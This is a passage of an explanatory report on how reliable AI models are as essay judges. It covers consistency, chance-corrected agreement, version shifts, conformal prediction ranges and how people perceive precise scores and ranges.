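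A judge can also give the same verdict each time because it relies on something irrelevant, such as the order of two answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judge models in *Reliability without Validity* and found two examples. Qwen3 8B scored 0.992 out of 1 for agreement with itself but favoured one position about 69% of the time, when an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 and favoured one position about 62% of the time.

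Scores out of ten can have the same fault. *Interrupting the Loop* (2026) used models to rate passages of machine-written text on qualities such as surprise. Claude Opus 5 gave one passage 5.24 one night and 4.48 the next. Claude Sonnet 5's scores appeared to vary much less, but only because so many of them were zero. Anyone choosing a judge by repeatability alone would have picked Sonnet, even though it made fewer distinctions.

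Lau argues that a consistently wrong judge is more useful than an erratic one, because people can learn to disregard it. This is true for a company that has checked the judge against correct answers, but an applicant who gets a 7 five times has no correct answer to compare it with.

### Agreement that chance would produce anyway

High agreement with human judges would be better evidence than high agreement with oneself, but a raw percentage exaggerates it. Suppose two readers each accept 95% of essays and choose them at random. They will still agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²), although neither has learned anything from the essays. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, again with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

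kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Norman and colleagues compared raw agreement with kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, in about 541,000 judgements. In one collection, judges picked the better of two answers, so guessing would be right about half the time. Qwen3 8B agreed with the human choice on 82.9% of pairs, but its kappa was only 0.62. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on 95.6%, with a kappa of 0.90. The correction matters most for mediocre judges, because guessing could account for more of their agreement.

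The gap between agreement and kappa was much larger on MT-Bench, the set of conversations that Haldar and Hockenmaier also used. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa of the 21 judges, 0.51, with 84.9% agreement. Chance, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason for such gaps, can't explain all of this one, because 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70 even if guessing were right half the time. The percentage also leaves out pairs that people called a tie, which probably accounts for much of the rest. A reported "85% agreement with humans" can therefore include lucky guesses and leave out the hardest cases.

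### The same request on the next day

A model can rank the same answers differently when asked again on another day. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) sent a judge model 100 requests, each asking it to rank ten proposed solutions to an arithmetic problem. At least a day later, they sent exactly the same requests to the same named model. The two rankings were identical for 78 of the requests, short of the pass mark of 99 that the researchers had set before collecting the data.

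This test is very strict, because ten solutions form 45 pairs and swapping any two neighbours counts as a failure. The judge picked the same winner in 95 of the 100 rankings, and 98.6% of the pairs stayed in the same order. Someone who needed only the best solution would have found the judge fairly dependable.

Zhu and Zhang then checked whether the delay was the cause. They sent the 100 requests five times a day on two days. Typically, 80.5% of rankings matched between two rounds on the same day and 80.0% between rounds on different days. In a second test over five days, the figures were 81.5% and 81.0%. So the judge was about as inconsistent within a day as from one day to the next. Typical same-day agreement for models from four providers ranged from 74% to 88%, and nothing in the technical information the models returned predicted which rankings would change.

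The researchers also ran a model on their own server, with software designed to prevent batch size from affecting the results. The model's rankings matched 98.7% of the time when the server was quiet and 89.3% when it was handling eight other streams of requests. Heavy traffic can evidently cause this much inconsistency, but Zhu and Zhang don't claim that it explains what happened at the four providers.

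### Replacing the judge

Another model, or a newer version of the same one, can give a different score for reasons that repeating the request won't reveal. In Sunkavalli's study, the twelve models agreed with the human marks about equally well on the order of the essays, with correlations between .47 and .56, but their average marks for the same essays differed by up to 219 points on the 1,000-point scale. The average marks of two trained human raters of American essays differed by about 1% of the scale, whereas the models' averages for those essays spanned 15% to 33% of it.

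The problem also affects scores for things other than essays. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* had three leading models use the same scoring guide to rate how exposed different jobs are to AI. The highest model's average score was 3.6 times the lowest's.

Updates have no predictable direction either. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays.

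| Older and newer model | Change in average mark (0–1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

An applicant who had an essay scored by Sonnet 4.5, improved it, and had it scored again by Sonnet 4.6 could see the score fall by more than a point out of ten. Sonnet 4.6 gave lower marks but ranked essays about as well, since its correlation with the human marks was .53, compared with .51 for Sonnet 4.5. Old scores can also become impossible to check if a model is withdrawn, as happened when the provider stopped offering Sonnet 4 to Sunkavalli partway through the study.

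A newer judge is not necessarily more accurate, either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested two series of models on four collections of human judgements. On one difficult collection, accuracy rose from 46% with the smallest Qwen3 model to 62% with the next size up. Further increases in size brought no clear gain, and successive releases of the MiniMax models never differed in accuracy by more than 2.2 percentage points. No judge did best on all four collections.

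Adding a constant to every new score will not always recover the old ones. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) points out that some items also change places in the ranking, and no uniform correction can put them back. The foundation should therefore score all 200 essays with one version. If it has to switch versions, it should first score some of the old essays with both. In Sunkavalli's tests, 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, but the 19-point shift took about 100. If the ranking has changed as well, the foundation should score every essay again.

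### What averaging removes

If a model's scores vary randomly around its own average, the mean of n separate runs has a typical random error of

s ÷ √n

Four runs halve the error of a single run, and it takes 25 to cut it to a fifth. But averaging leaves any bias that the runs share. The typical total error is

√(bias² + s² ÷ n)

The table uses the run-to-run standard deviation of 43 from the Brazilian essays and adds an invented model that marks 100 points too low.

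| Runs | Random error | Total error with the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 109 |
| 4 | 22 | 102 |
| 25 | 9 | 100 |

After 25 runs, the average looks precise to within about nine points, but it is still 100 points off. Sunkavalli writes that repetition "sharpens a biased estimate". A model can also score one essay too low even when its scores are right on average across essays, and more runs won't correct that either.

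Repeated votes have the same limit. Yang and colleagues found that the smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The runs mostly made the same mistakes. If errors have a correlation of ρ, the number of independent votes that n votes are worth is

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For the Qwen3 models, the correlation between votes (ρ) was about 0.95, so five votes were equivalent to 1.04 independent votes. For the MiniMax models, ρ was about 0.7, and five votes were equivalent to 1.3 independent votes.

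Asking different models helps if their biases point in different directions, but they often point the same way. Eleven of the twelve models in Sunkavalli's study marked the Brazilian essays lower than the human markers had, and averaging all twelve would give marks about 88 points below the human ones. The human marks came from online practice services and are only a rough standard, but without essays that people had already marked, more runs or more models could not have revealed the gap.

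Ignoring this would hurt the foundation most, because it uses a cut-off. With a pass mark of 600, the harshest of the cheaper models failed essays that the human markers had passed in 56% of all cases. Correcting the model's average score with 100 human-marked essays reduced this to 10%, but the model then passed another 16% of the essays that should have failed.

More runs also can't separate essays the model judges equally good. In an earlier experiment, Zhu and Zhang asked a model how likely each of four arithmetic solutions was to be correct. Its estimates typically changed by 0.007 when it was asked again, but the closest two solutions were usually less than a billionth apart. The researchers then simulated up to 500 samples for each judgement, or 748,000 requests in all, and the ranking never became stable enough to pass their test. They had made the task unusually hard, because in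 84% of problems the four solutions were all correct or all wrong. Most sets of essays vary more than that, but the foundation should still expect some ties that no number of runs will break.

### One reply in a chat

The applicant normally sees a single score and can't tell whether it was typical. If the assistant can pass the essay to several fresh copies of itself, it can get a separate score from each and report them all. Otherwise, it can tell the applicant how to repeat the scoring in new conversations and say that another one might give a 6 or an 8. Writing "7, 7, 8" in one response and averaging the numbers doesn't solve the problem, because the earlier scores can influence the later ones.

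Asking the assistant how confident it is may not replace repeating the score, because its statement of confidence is also generated text and may change from one run to the next. Asking would save time if a model that output "very sure" with a 7 also gave a 7 on nearly every run. Norman and colleagues left the calibration of judges' confidence to future work because most providers in their study didn't release the probabilities they needed.

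A developer can test whether a model's stated confidence matches how much its scores vary. For each of 50 essays, the model first gives a score and predicts how many of ten new conversations would produce the same one. The developer runs those ten conversations and compares the results with the prediction. If essays with a prediction of nine get the same score about nine times, the assistant can reasonably tell users how much its score is likely to move. Without such a test on the same model and similar essays, it shouldn't present its confidence as a measure of how much the score would vary.

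A model that accurately predicts whether it would repeat a verdict may still be biased. Qwen3 8B could have truthfully said that it would nearly always give the same verdict again, even though it favoured one position.

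## Turning the variation into a range

Once an assistant knows that its score varies, it can report a range, such as "6 to 8", instead of a single number. A range can also be falsely precise. If the assistant calls "6 to 8" a 90% range, someone must be able to check how often its 90% ranges contain the right score.

### What the range should contain

That counting requires a question with an answer people can learn. Nobody ever gets the answer to "How good is this essay?", but anyone can hire a panel of experienced teachers and find out what score they give it on average. The range then becomes a forecast of that average, which can turn out right or wrong.

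If half the teachers give a risky essay a 9 and the other half give it a 4, a range around 6.5 correctly forecasts the average but describes an opinion no teacher holds. The range also reflects the panel's prejudices, as it does with ratings of faces. The applicant would probably rather know what one admissions reader will think, and that reader may disagree with teachers.

The size of the panel also matters, because a range for the panel's average mark can be narrower than a range for one teacher's mark. Someone with money for 300 marks could buy three for each of 100 essays, which gives a steadier average for each essay, or one for each of 300 essays, which gives more cases to check the ranges against. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) presents a framework for making this trade-off.

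### One essay, three totals

If an essay gets 8 for argument, 5 for evidence and 7 for style, its total depends on how much each score counts.

| Weights (argument, evidence, style) | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | (8 + 5 + 7) ÷ 3 | 6.7 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 4.8 + 1.5 + 0.7 | 7.0 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 1.6 + 3.0 + 1.4 | 6.0 |

The score ranges from 6.0 to 7.0 because "rate my essay" doesn't specify how much weight each criterion gets, so scoring the essay more times won't narrow the range. If an assistant gives one overall score without mentioning weights, the applicant can't tell which ones it used.

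Weights can also change which of two essays wins. A second essay with 6 for argument and 7 each for evidence and style ties with the first under equal weights. It loses 6.4 to 7.0 when argument counts most and wins 6.8 to 6.0 when evidence does. The foundation should therefore choose its weights before it sees any scores, or its staff may drift towards weights that favour an essay they like. In a chat, the assistant can ask what the college values, or give the three scores without a total.

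### The standard error of measurement

Suppose the applicant settles on equal weights. The total of 6.7 still contains measurement error, and a standard formula from educational testing estimates its size:

SEM = SD × √(1 − reliability)

SEM is the standard error of measurement, and SD is the standard deviation of scores across many essays. Reliability here is a share of variance, like the ICC. If the SD is 1.5, the variance is 2.25. With a reliability of 0.70, 30% of that variance, or 0.675, is error. The SEM is the square root of 0.675, or 0.82. If the errors follow a bell curve, 95% of them are smaller than 1.96 times the SEM, so the range is 6.7 ± 1.6, or about 5.1 to 8.3.

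Comparing two essays involves the error in both scores. The variances of these errors add, so the SEM of the difference is 0.82 × √2, or 1.16, and the scores must differ by about 2.3 points for the difference to be clear at the 95% level. If one essay gets 6.7 and another gets 8.0, the second is still more likely to be the better one, but the gap is too small to be confident. For two drafts of the same essay, a smaller gap may be enough, because a reader who dislikes the topic will mark both down.

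In the next table, the SD stays at 1.5 and only the reliability changes. The last two rows use the agreement between the Dutch admissions readers, with and without written scale descriptions.

| Reliability | SEM | 95% range for a 6.7 | Gap needed between two essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.47 | 5.7 to 7.6 | 1.3 |
| 0.70 | 0.82 | 5.1 to 8.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.50 | 1.06 | 4.6 to 8.7 | 2.9 |
| 0.32 | 1.24 | 4.2 to 9.1 | 3.4 |

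The meaning of the range depends on where the reliability figure comes from. If the 0.70 measures agreement between teachers who marked the same essays, the range allows for the chance of getting one teacher rather than another. If it comes from running one model repeatedly, the range only shows where that model's average probably lies, and the panel's average could be well outside it. The formula also gives every essay a range of the same width, so an essay with a 9 would get 7.4 to 10.6, which goes past the top of the scale.

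If the weights are still open, each total has its own range. With the same error for all three, the ranges together run from 4.4 (6.0 − 1.6) to 8.6 (7.0 + 1.6). It's better to report the error separately from the spread caused by the weights, because the applicant can remove a full point of that width by finding out how the college weighs evidence.

### Using the model's probabilities

A developer who can see the probabilities of the possible scores can compute a range from them as well as a mean. The mean works even if only the likeliest scores are visible. In a thread about GPT-3.5, goodside (2023) proposed using the top five, in an example that starts with 50 at a probability of 0.7396 and 60 at 0.1027. Using only those two:

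(50 × 0.7396 + 60 × 0.1027) ÷ (0.7396 + 0.1027) = 51.2

The division is necessary because the visible probabilities don't add up to 1. Each score also has to be a single token, because otherwise its probability is spread over several steps.

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues get a range in *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) by ranking the possible answers from most to least likely and adding up their probabilities until they reach the target. The range runs from the lowest answer included to the highest. For example, the model described earlier gave a probability of 15% to a 6, 45% to a 7, 35% to an 8 and 5% to a 9. Its 90% range is 6 to 8, because the 7 and 8 add up to 80% and the 6 brings the total to 95%.

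They tested this on estimation questions, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, with answers given as powers of ten. The table shows the coverage of GPT-4o mini's ranges, which is how often they contained the correct answer.

| Coverage requested | Range the model wrote | Range from its probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

The probabilities did much better than the ranges the model wrote, although they still fell short. They may do worse when a model is judging. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) had models decide whether passages were relevant to a query, and the models' average confidence was above 95% for both right and wrong verdicts. A 90% range built from such probabilities would usually contain only one option. The probabilities describe what the model is likely to write, which may differ from what a panel of teachers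 would think.

Repeated sampling gives a similar range without access to the probabilities. The developer scores the essay 20 times and drops the highest and lowest scores, and the remaining 18 span roughly the middle 90%. This method has the same weakness, since the range has no width if the model always answers 7. The developer can make the spread more informative by varying what the request leaves open between runs, such as the weight given to each criterion.

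### Asking the model how sure it is

The easiest method is to ask for a range directly: "Give the lowest and highest average score this panel might give, so that you are 95% sure." Recent models are bad at this. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for 400 population statistics, such as the percentage of Americans who had smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The models' 95% ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. The figure was about 43% for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 10% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

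When the models reasoned more, they wrote somewhat wider ranges, but the coverage did not reliably improve. These were questions of fact, and no one has shown that models do better when they forecast a panel's opinion of an essay. Until someone does, an applicant should read "I'm 95% sure it's between 6 and 8" as a guess with an unsupported percentage.

Asking for a 99% range gets hardly more coverage than asking for a 90% range. Epstein and colleagues suggest that this is because, in each reply, a model uses only part of its set of possible answers and gives a range as if that part were the whole set. If the part holds 65% of the probability, a "90%" range covers 0.9 × 65%, or 59%, and a "99%" range covers 64%. Each new reply uses a different part, so a developer could request the range many times, then take a low percentile of the lower ends and a high percentile of the upper ends. The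 explanation is still a hypothesis. The fix also assumes that the full set of possible answers is accurate, so it would not help with a model that marks two points lower than the panel.

Asking a model for its confidence in a single score works no better. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) had models rate their confidence in each of four answers to a question. Only one answer could be right, so the ratings should have added up to 100%. The total averaged between 198% and 315%, depending on how the researchers measured confidence, when the answers were presented as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they were presented as the user's. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), the confidence of judges such as GPT-4o clustered between 90% and 100%, while their accuracy was far lower.

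One prompt in *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) asks a judge "how likely your answer is to be correct", which has no clear answer if 7 and 8 are equally correct scores for an essay. A developer who wants the judge to state its confidence should instead ask how likely each score from 1 to 10 is to be the panel's rounded average, and check that the ten probabilities add up to 100%. The probabilities will then be consistent with each other, but they can still be overconfident.

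### Conformal prediction

None of these methods looks at how wrong the model has been before. Conformal prediction does, and it sets the width of the range from past errors. A university department could use it like this:

1. Collect essays that a panel has already marked and that nobody used to choose the model or the prompt. Say there are 99.
2. Have the model score each one, and record how far its score is from the panel's average, ignoring the direction.
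3. Sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest and take the 90th. Say it is 1.4 points.
4. Add and subtract 1.4 for every new essay. The essay with 6.7 gets a range of 5.3 to 8.1.

The reasoning behind step 3 is simple. If the new essay comes from the same pool as the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. The chance that it is no larger than the 90th of the old errors is therefore at least 90%. This holds even if the errors don't follow a bell curve, and even if the model is a poor judge, in which case the ranges are simply wide. In general, with n marked essays and a share α of misses allowed, the developer takes the error in position

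(n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

A 90% range therefore needs at least nine marked essays. With exactly nine, the largest error sets the width, so the width would vary a lot from one set of essays to another. Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* that coverage became higher and steadier as they used more marked examples.

The simple version gives every essay a range of the same width. Hobor and colleagues instead divided each past error by the width of the range the model had stated. Suppose the resulting multiplier is 1.5. An essay scored 7 with a stated range of 6 to 8 then gets 7 ± 3, while one scored 7 with a stated range of 6.8 to 7.2 gets 7 ± 0.6. Their method brought coverage close to 95% for most of their models and topics. So a model's stated ranges can be useful inputs to this calculation even when the percentages attached to them are wrong.

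### How wide the ranges turn out to be

Sheng and colleagues applied nine versions of conformal prediction to machine-written summaries and reasoning, which people had rated from 1 to 5. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) did the same for a model that judges responses to images. *Beyond the Score* (Karim, Wang and Yuan, 2025) is the closest to the applicant's request, as it used essays people wrote for school and for English-language exams. All three aimed for 90% coverage. The rows from Sheng and colleagues show one of their better methods with GPT-4o mini as the judge.

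| What the models scored | Scale | Coverage | Average range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, consistency with the article | 1 to 5 | 92% | 0.7 points |
| Summaries, coherence | 1 to 5 | 93% | 2.6 points |
| Reasoning about a reading passage | 1 to 5 | 89% | 2.9 points |
| Responses to images | 1 to 5 | 90% | 3.1 points |
| School essays | 2 to 12 | 91% | 2.7 to 3.5 possible scores |
| Essays by learners of English (TOEFL) | Low, medium, high | 89% | 1.3 bands |
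| Essays by learners of English (Cambridge) | Low, medium, high | 88% to 95% | 1.7 to 2.3 bands |

A scale from 1 to 5 is four points wide, so the coherence ranges cover about two thirds of it. For the Cambridge essays, one model's ranges had to include an average of 2.3 of the three bands to reach 95%, so a teacher would learn little from them about where an essay falls on the scale.

The results for the school essays are more encouraging. The models picked the exact mark only 50% to 54% of the time, but a set of about three marks contained it 91% of the time. On a ten-point scale, that would be something like "6, 7 or 8". However, Karim and colleagues had first trained the models on 1,248 marked essays on the same question. A general assistant marking essays on a question from an unfamiliar college would probably need a wider range.

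Past errors can also correct a biased score. GPT-4o mini's fluency scores for the summaries missed the average of three human raters by 1.98 points. Averaging by token probability reduced the miss to 1.73, while the midpoint of the conformal range missed by 0.49. The midpoints ranked the summaries hardly any better, with a rank correlation of .33 against .32 for the probability averages. The simple version above doesn't correct this bias, because its range is centred on the model's own score. A department whose model marks a point too low should first subtract that average error, estimated from separate essays, or its ranges will be needlessly wide.

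Sheng and colleagues also showed the judge its own range and asked it to score again. When the original score was outside the range, the judge often kept it, apparently because it could give only whole numbers and a full point was too large a change. In one case the score was 4 and the range was 4.33 to 5. When they allowed scores between whole numbers, the judge typically moved to 4.33, the nearest end of the range.

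On a scale with fixed steps, a small error in a range's width can exclude the right mark. A range of 2.2 to 3.9, for example, contains only one whole number. Adjusting the ends to scores that people could give raised coverage in these tests, in one case from 86% to 96%.

### When new essays differ from old ones

The guarantee depends on the new essays being enough like the old ones that shuffling the two groups together would make no difference. Statisticians call this exchangeability. Karim and colleagues warn that a new topic or a different mix of candidates could weaken it in a real exam.

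A model update can also make the range unreliable. If the model's errors follow a bell curve and ±1.4 covers 90% of them, and a new version marks everything one point lower, the same ±1.4 covers only about 68%. Nothing in the output would show the change. To detect it, the department would have to mark some new essays itself and count how often the model's mark is off by more than 1.4.

Applicants who revise their essays until a model rates them highly can make a range based on past errors unreliable, because their scores will probably be too high by more than those errors suggest.

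It's unclear how far a correction fitted on one kind of work carries over to another. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that several earlier studies of judges' confidence had not tested this. Lin's correction for the decision model Jev did carry over, but only from one set of search results to another.

When a task is ambiguous, the "correct" label in the marked set may be only one of several. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026) explains that standard conformal prediction may then fall below its stated coverage, and describes a variant that repeats the same item with different labels. For essays, this would mean keeping every teacher's mark in the calibration set, not only the most common one.

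Even when the assumption holds, 90% is an average over all essays. If 80% of applicants are native speakers whose ranges have 95% coverage, and the other 20% are second-language writers whose ranges have 70%, the overall figure is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70%, or 90%. The department has to check each group separately to find the gap. If its teachers mark awkward English down unfairly, this check won't reveal it, because it compares the ranges with the teachers' own marks.

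### Why "between 1 and 10" is a bad answer

Coverage alone is easy to achieve. On a ten-point scale, the range "between 1 and 10" always contains the right score but gives the applicant no information. In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, some methods returned "1 to 5" for every item on a five-point scale.

The interval score, also called the Winkler score, penalises both width and misses, so lower is better:

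interval score = width + (2 ÷ α) × distance by which the range misses

For a 95% range, α is 0.05, so each point of distance adds a penalty of 40. The table compares three ranges for the essay with a total of 6.7. The last column gives the long-run average if the panel's scores follow a bell curve around 6.7 with a standard deviation of 0.82.

| Range | Panel gives 6.7 | Panel gives 6.2 | Panel gives 8.5 | Long-run average |
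|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 5.1 to 8.3 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 11.2 | 3.8 |
| 6.6 to 6.8 | 0.2 | 16.2 | 68.2 | 22.6 |

The narrow range scores very well when the panel happens to give 6.7, but over many essays it does worse than "1 to 10". The score also rewards an honest width. Moving one end outward by 0.1 always adds a penalty of 0.1, and it removes a penalty of about 4 points (40 × 0.1) when the panel's score lies beyond that end. The move improves the average score only if that happens more than one time in 40, or 2.5%. The best range therefore leaves out 2.5% at each end, as a 95% range should.

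The interval score can also change which method looks better. For GPT-4o mini's 90% ranges, switching from the model's stated ranges to ranges based on its token probabilities raised coverage from 63% to 85%. But the average interval score worsened from 27.9 to 33.3, because the added width raised the score by more than the avoided misses lowered it. Conformal prediction improved the interval score for every model that Epstein and colleagues tested it on, by about a quarter on average at the 90% level and by more than half at 99%.

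### When teachers would accept more than one score

All these checks treat the panel's marks as the only correct ones, although a teacher who gave one mark might have accepted another. This can make the wrong model look best, as an invented example shows.

| | Scores they would accept | Score when forced to pick one |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 7 or 8 | 7 |
| Model A | 7 or 8 | 8 |
| Model B | 6 or 7 | 7 |

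Model B is perfect and model A is wrong if the department compares single scores, but comparing every acceptable score shows that model A matches the teachers exactly, while model B's range includes a 6 that they would reject. Collecting more single marks from the same teachers wouldn't show which scores each teacher accepts, because an even split between 7 and 8 could come from teachers who each accept only one of those scores or from teachers who all accept both.

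Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, tested how much this matters across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges chosen by their agreement with single ratings performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by asking for every acceptable rating. In an earlier version of the paper, which tested eight models, the best judge of toxic comments, Mistral Small, ranked second to last when compared on single ratings.

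The human raters in these data sets had given only single ratings, so the researchers simulated which other ratings they would have accepted, under a range of assumptions. The 31% therefore shows how bad the problem can get, and it may be smaller with real raters. The method also needs a list of options, so it suits a five-point scale but not scores from 0 to 100. It doesn't need both kinds of rating for every item, since having both for 100 items worked almost as well.

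Asking for every acceptable score produces a different kind of range. "A 7 or an 8 would be fair" means both scores are correct. "Between 5.3 and 8.1, nine times out of ten" means the panel will give one average and the assistant doesn't know which. Having more marked essays could narrow the second range, but not the first. If the foundation's cut-off is 7.5, it has to decide for itself what to do with an essay that deserves either a 7 or an 8. Inviting the applicant seems the kinder rule.

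### With and without marked essays

The foundation can use its ranges to choose which essays staff should read, namely those whose range includes the cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 6.5, the scores follow a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the range is ±1.4. About 65% of the ranges will include the cut-off, so staff would have to read about 130 of the 200 essays. That probably saves less work than the foundation hoped, but the model's errors are too large to justify skipping more.

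In a chat, the assistant has no marked essays to compare its scores with, and so no record of its errors. This means it can't honestly attach "90%" to any range it gives the applicant. It can still give the scores of 8, 5 and 7, show that the total runs from 6.0 to 7.0 depending on what the college values, and add that a panel of teachers could well give a total a point or more outside that range.

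## Wording the answer

Suppose the assistant has read the applicant's draft, would give it a 7, and thinks a 6 or an 8 would be just as defensible. The table compares six replies it could send.

| Reply | What the applicant learns | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| "7.4." | The assistant thinks the draft is fairly good | The standard, the reasons, and that a second request might produce a 6.8 |
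| "7. The opening is vivid, but the third paragraph repeats the second." | The rough level and what to fix | How far another reader might disagree |
| "Between 6 and 8." | The rough level, and that a 9 would be too generous | What to fix, and where the uncertainty comes from |
| "Solid but not yet strong." | The draft needs more work | How much more, and where "strong" begins |
| "Writing is subjective, and different readers will respond differently." | Nothing about this draft | The assistant's opinion |
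| "I'd rather not put a number on it, but the opening is vivid, the third paragraph repeats the second, and it needs one more revision." | What to fix, and that the draft isn't ready | How it would compare with other essays on a scale |

One way to spot an empty reply is to ask whether the assistant could have written it without reading the essay. "Writing is subjective" could be said of any essay. "Solid but not yet strong" is a judgment of this one, but it would be much clearer if the applicant could see the other labels, such as weak, fair, strong and outstanding. An assistant that refuses to give a score but gives full feedback still reveals most of its opinion of the essay.

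An assistant can give a whole number, a range and a reason in two sentences: "I'd give it a 7, though a 6 or an 8 would be fair. The third paragraph repeats the second." Whether this works depends on how people interpret numbers, ranges and hedges.

### What people hear in an exact number

People tend to think someone who gives exact figures is more confident. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes experiments in which volunteers chose advisers and clearly preferred the more precise ones. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* gives the details. In one experiment, people read answers such as "2,611 miles" or "2,600 miles" and judged those who gave more significant digits to be more confident. In another, 163 people played a paid price-guessing game in which they saw audience members suggest figures such as $60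 or $63, then chose advisers from among them for later rounds.

When a person gives a precise number, it is sensible to take the precision as a sign of accuracy. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that estimates with more significant figures tended to be more accurate, and that precision gave information about a person's confidence that their own confidence rating did not. Precision is a poor clue with a chat assistant, whose decimals may carry no extra information.

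Exact figures can also reduce trust. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* notes that people may take precision as a sign of expertise unless it seems unwarranted, so an applicant who doubts that essays can be scored to a tenth of a point may trust the assistant less for writing 7.4. *Context, precision, and social perception* compared "forty-nine minutes", "about fifty minutes" and "fifty minutes", and found that the exact and approximate versions affected people's impressions of the speaker differently. Impressions of plain "fifty minutes" were more flexible. A plain "7" could likewise mean exactly or roughly 7.

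### Why people forgive a narrow range that misses

A wide range may disappoint people even when it is right. *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) describes an earlier experiment in which people compared two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987: "140 to 150" and "50 to 300". The participants knew that the answer was 159, yet 90% preferred the narrow range, which does not include it.

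That is less foolish than it sounds. The middle of the narrow range is 145, which is 14 countries off, and the middle of the wide one is 175, which is 16 off. As a best guess, the narrow range was slightly closer. Yaniv and Foster explain such choices as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness, which they first proposed in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*. They measure accuracy relative to the precision a speaker claims:

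normalised error = (correct answer − middle of the range) ÷ width of the range

The narrow range has a normalised error of 1.4 and the wide range has one of about −0.06. The wide range is far more accurate by this measure, but most people thought the extra accuracy wasn't worth the loss of information.

People seem to make the same trade-off when they produce ranges. When Yaniv and Foster asked students for 95% ranges, only 43% contained the answer, about the same as for the best of the models that gave 95% ranges for population statistics. Asking for 95% certainty didn't make the students' ranges any wider than those of another group, who answered as if a friend had asked in casual conversation.

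Yaniv and Foster suggest that timing adds to the pressure to sound exact, because listeners can judge at once whether a forecast is informative but learn only later whether it is accurate. An applicant may never learn whether an assistant's forecast was accurate, so the assistant has a strong incentive to seem helpful by sounding more exact than it should.

The pressure to give a precise answer is worst for someone who knows little, since any range they could honestly give would be too wide to be useful. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people in this position often gave more precise answers than they were confident in, and that a "don't know" option let them avoid doing so. An assistant should use that option too. If it thinks a poem in a dialect it barely understands could be anything from a 3 to a 9, it should say it can't judge the poem.

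### Ranges and hedges

Communicators sometimes worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce their audience's trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that tested this with 5,780 people. In the first, participants read that an estimated 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Some also saw a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Others read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Other groups read similar texts about tigers in India and global temperatures.

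Across the three topics, trust in the number averaged 4.52 out of 7 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with a range and 3.51 with the verbal hedge. Over the four online experiments, the range lowered trust by 0.15 standard deviations and the hedge by 0.55. Trust in the people behind the number hardly changed with a range and fell slightly with a hedge. In the fifth experiment, on the BBC News website, adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% made readers see the figure as a little less certain but did not noticeably lower their trust in it.

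Readers should lose only a little trust in an estimate when its range is small. The unemployment range extends only about 5% either side of the estimate, and readers who saw only "somewhat higher or lower" may have imagined a much wider one. A range of 6 to 8 covers a large part of a ten-point scale, so the applicant should lose more trust in the 7.

Giving a score as a range may not convey how uncertain it is, because people pay little attention to the range's width. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range, readers' sense of how uncertain the number was barely changed. The assistant should therefore explain what the width means for the decision, for instance by saying, "That's too rough to tell you whether this draft is better than your last one."

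Readers didn't notice any uncertainty when the only sign of it was "estimated" or "around". In one experiment, a range on its own lowered trust by about half a point out of 7, but the same range next to a central figure did not noticeably lower it. People may therefore trust "a 7, though 6 or 8 would be fair" more than "between 6 and 8". All of these numbers were official statistics, which have a correct value, and nobody in the experiments was reading a verdict on their own work.

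### When a model sounds unsure

Expressing uncertainty should help people tell good answers from bad ones. If it only makes them trust every answer less, they will reject good advice along with bad. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley tested this in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), using 210 participants and recordings of a puzzle game. In each recording, a person described a puzzle piece, and an AI that couldn't see the finished picture picked a piece and placed it. The participants judged whether it had picked the right one.

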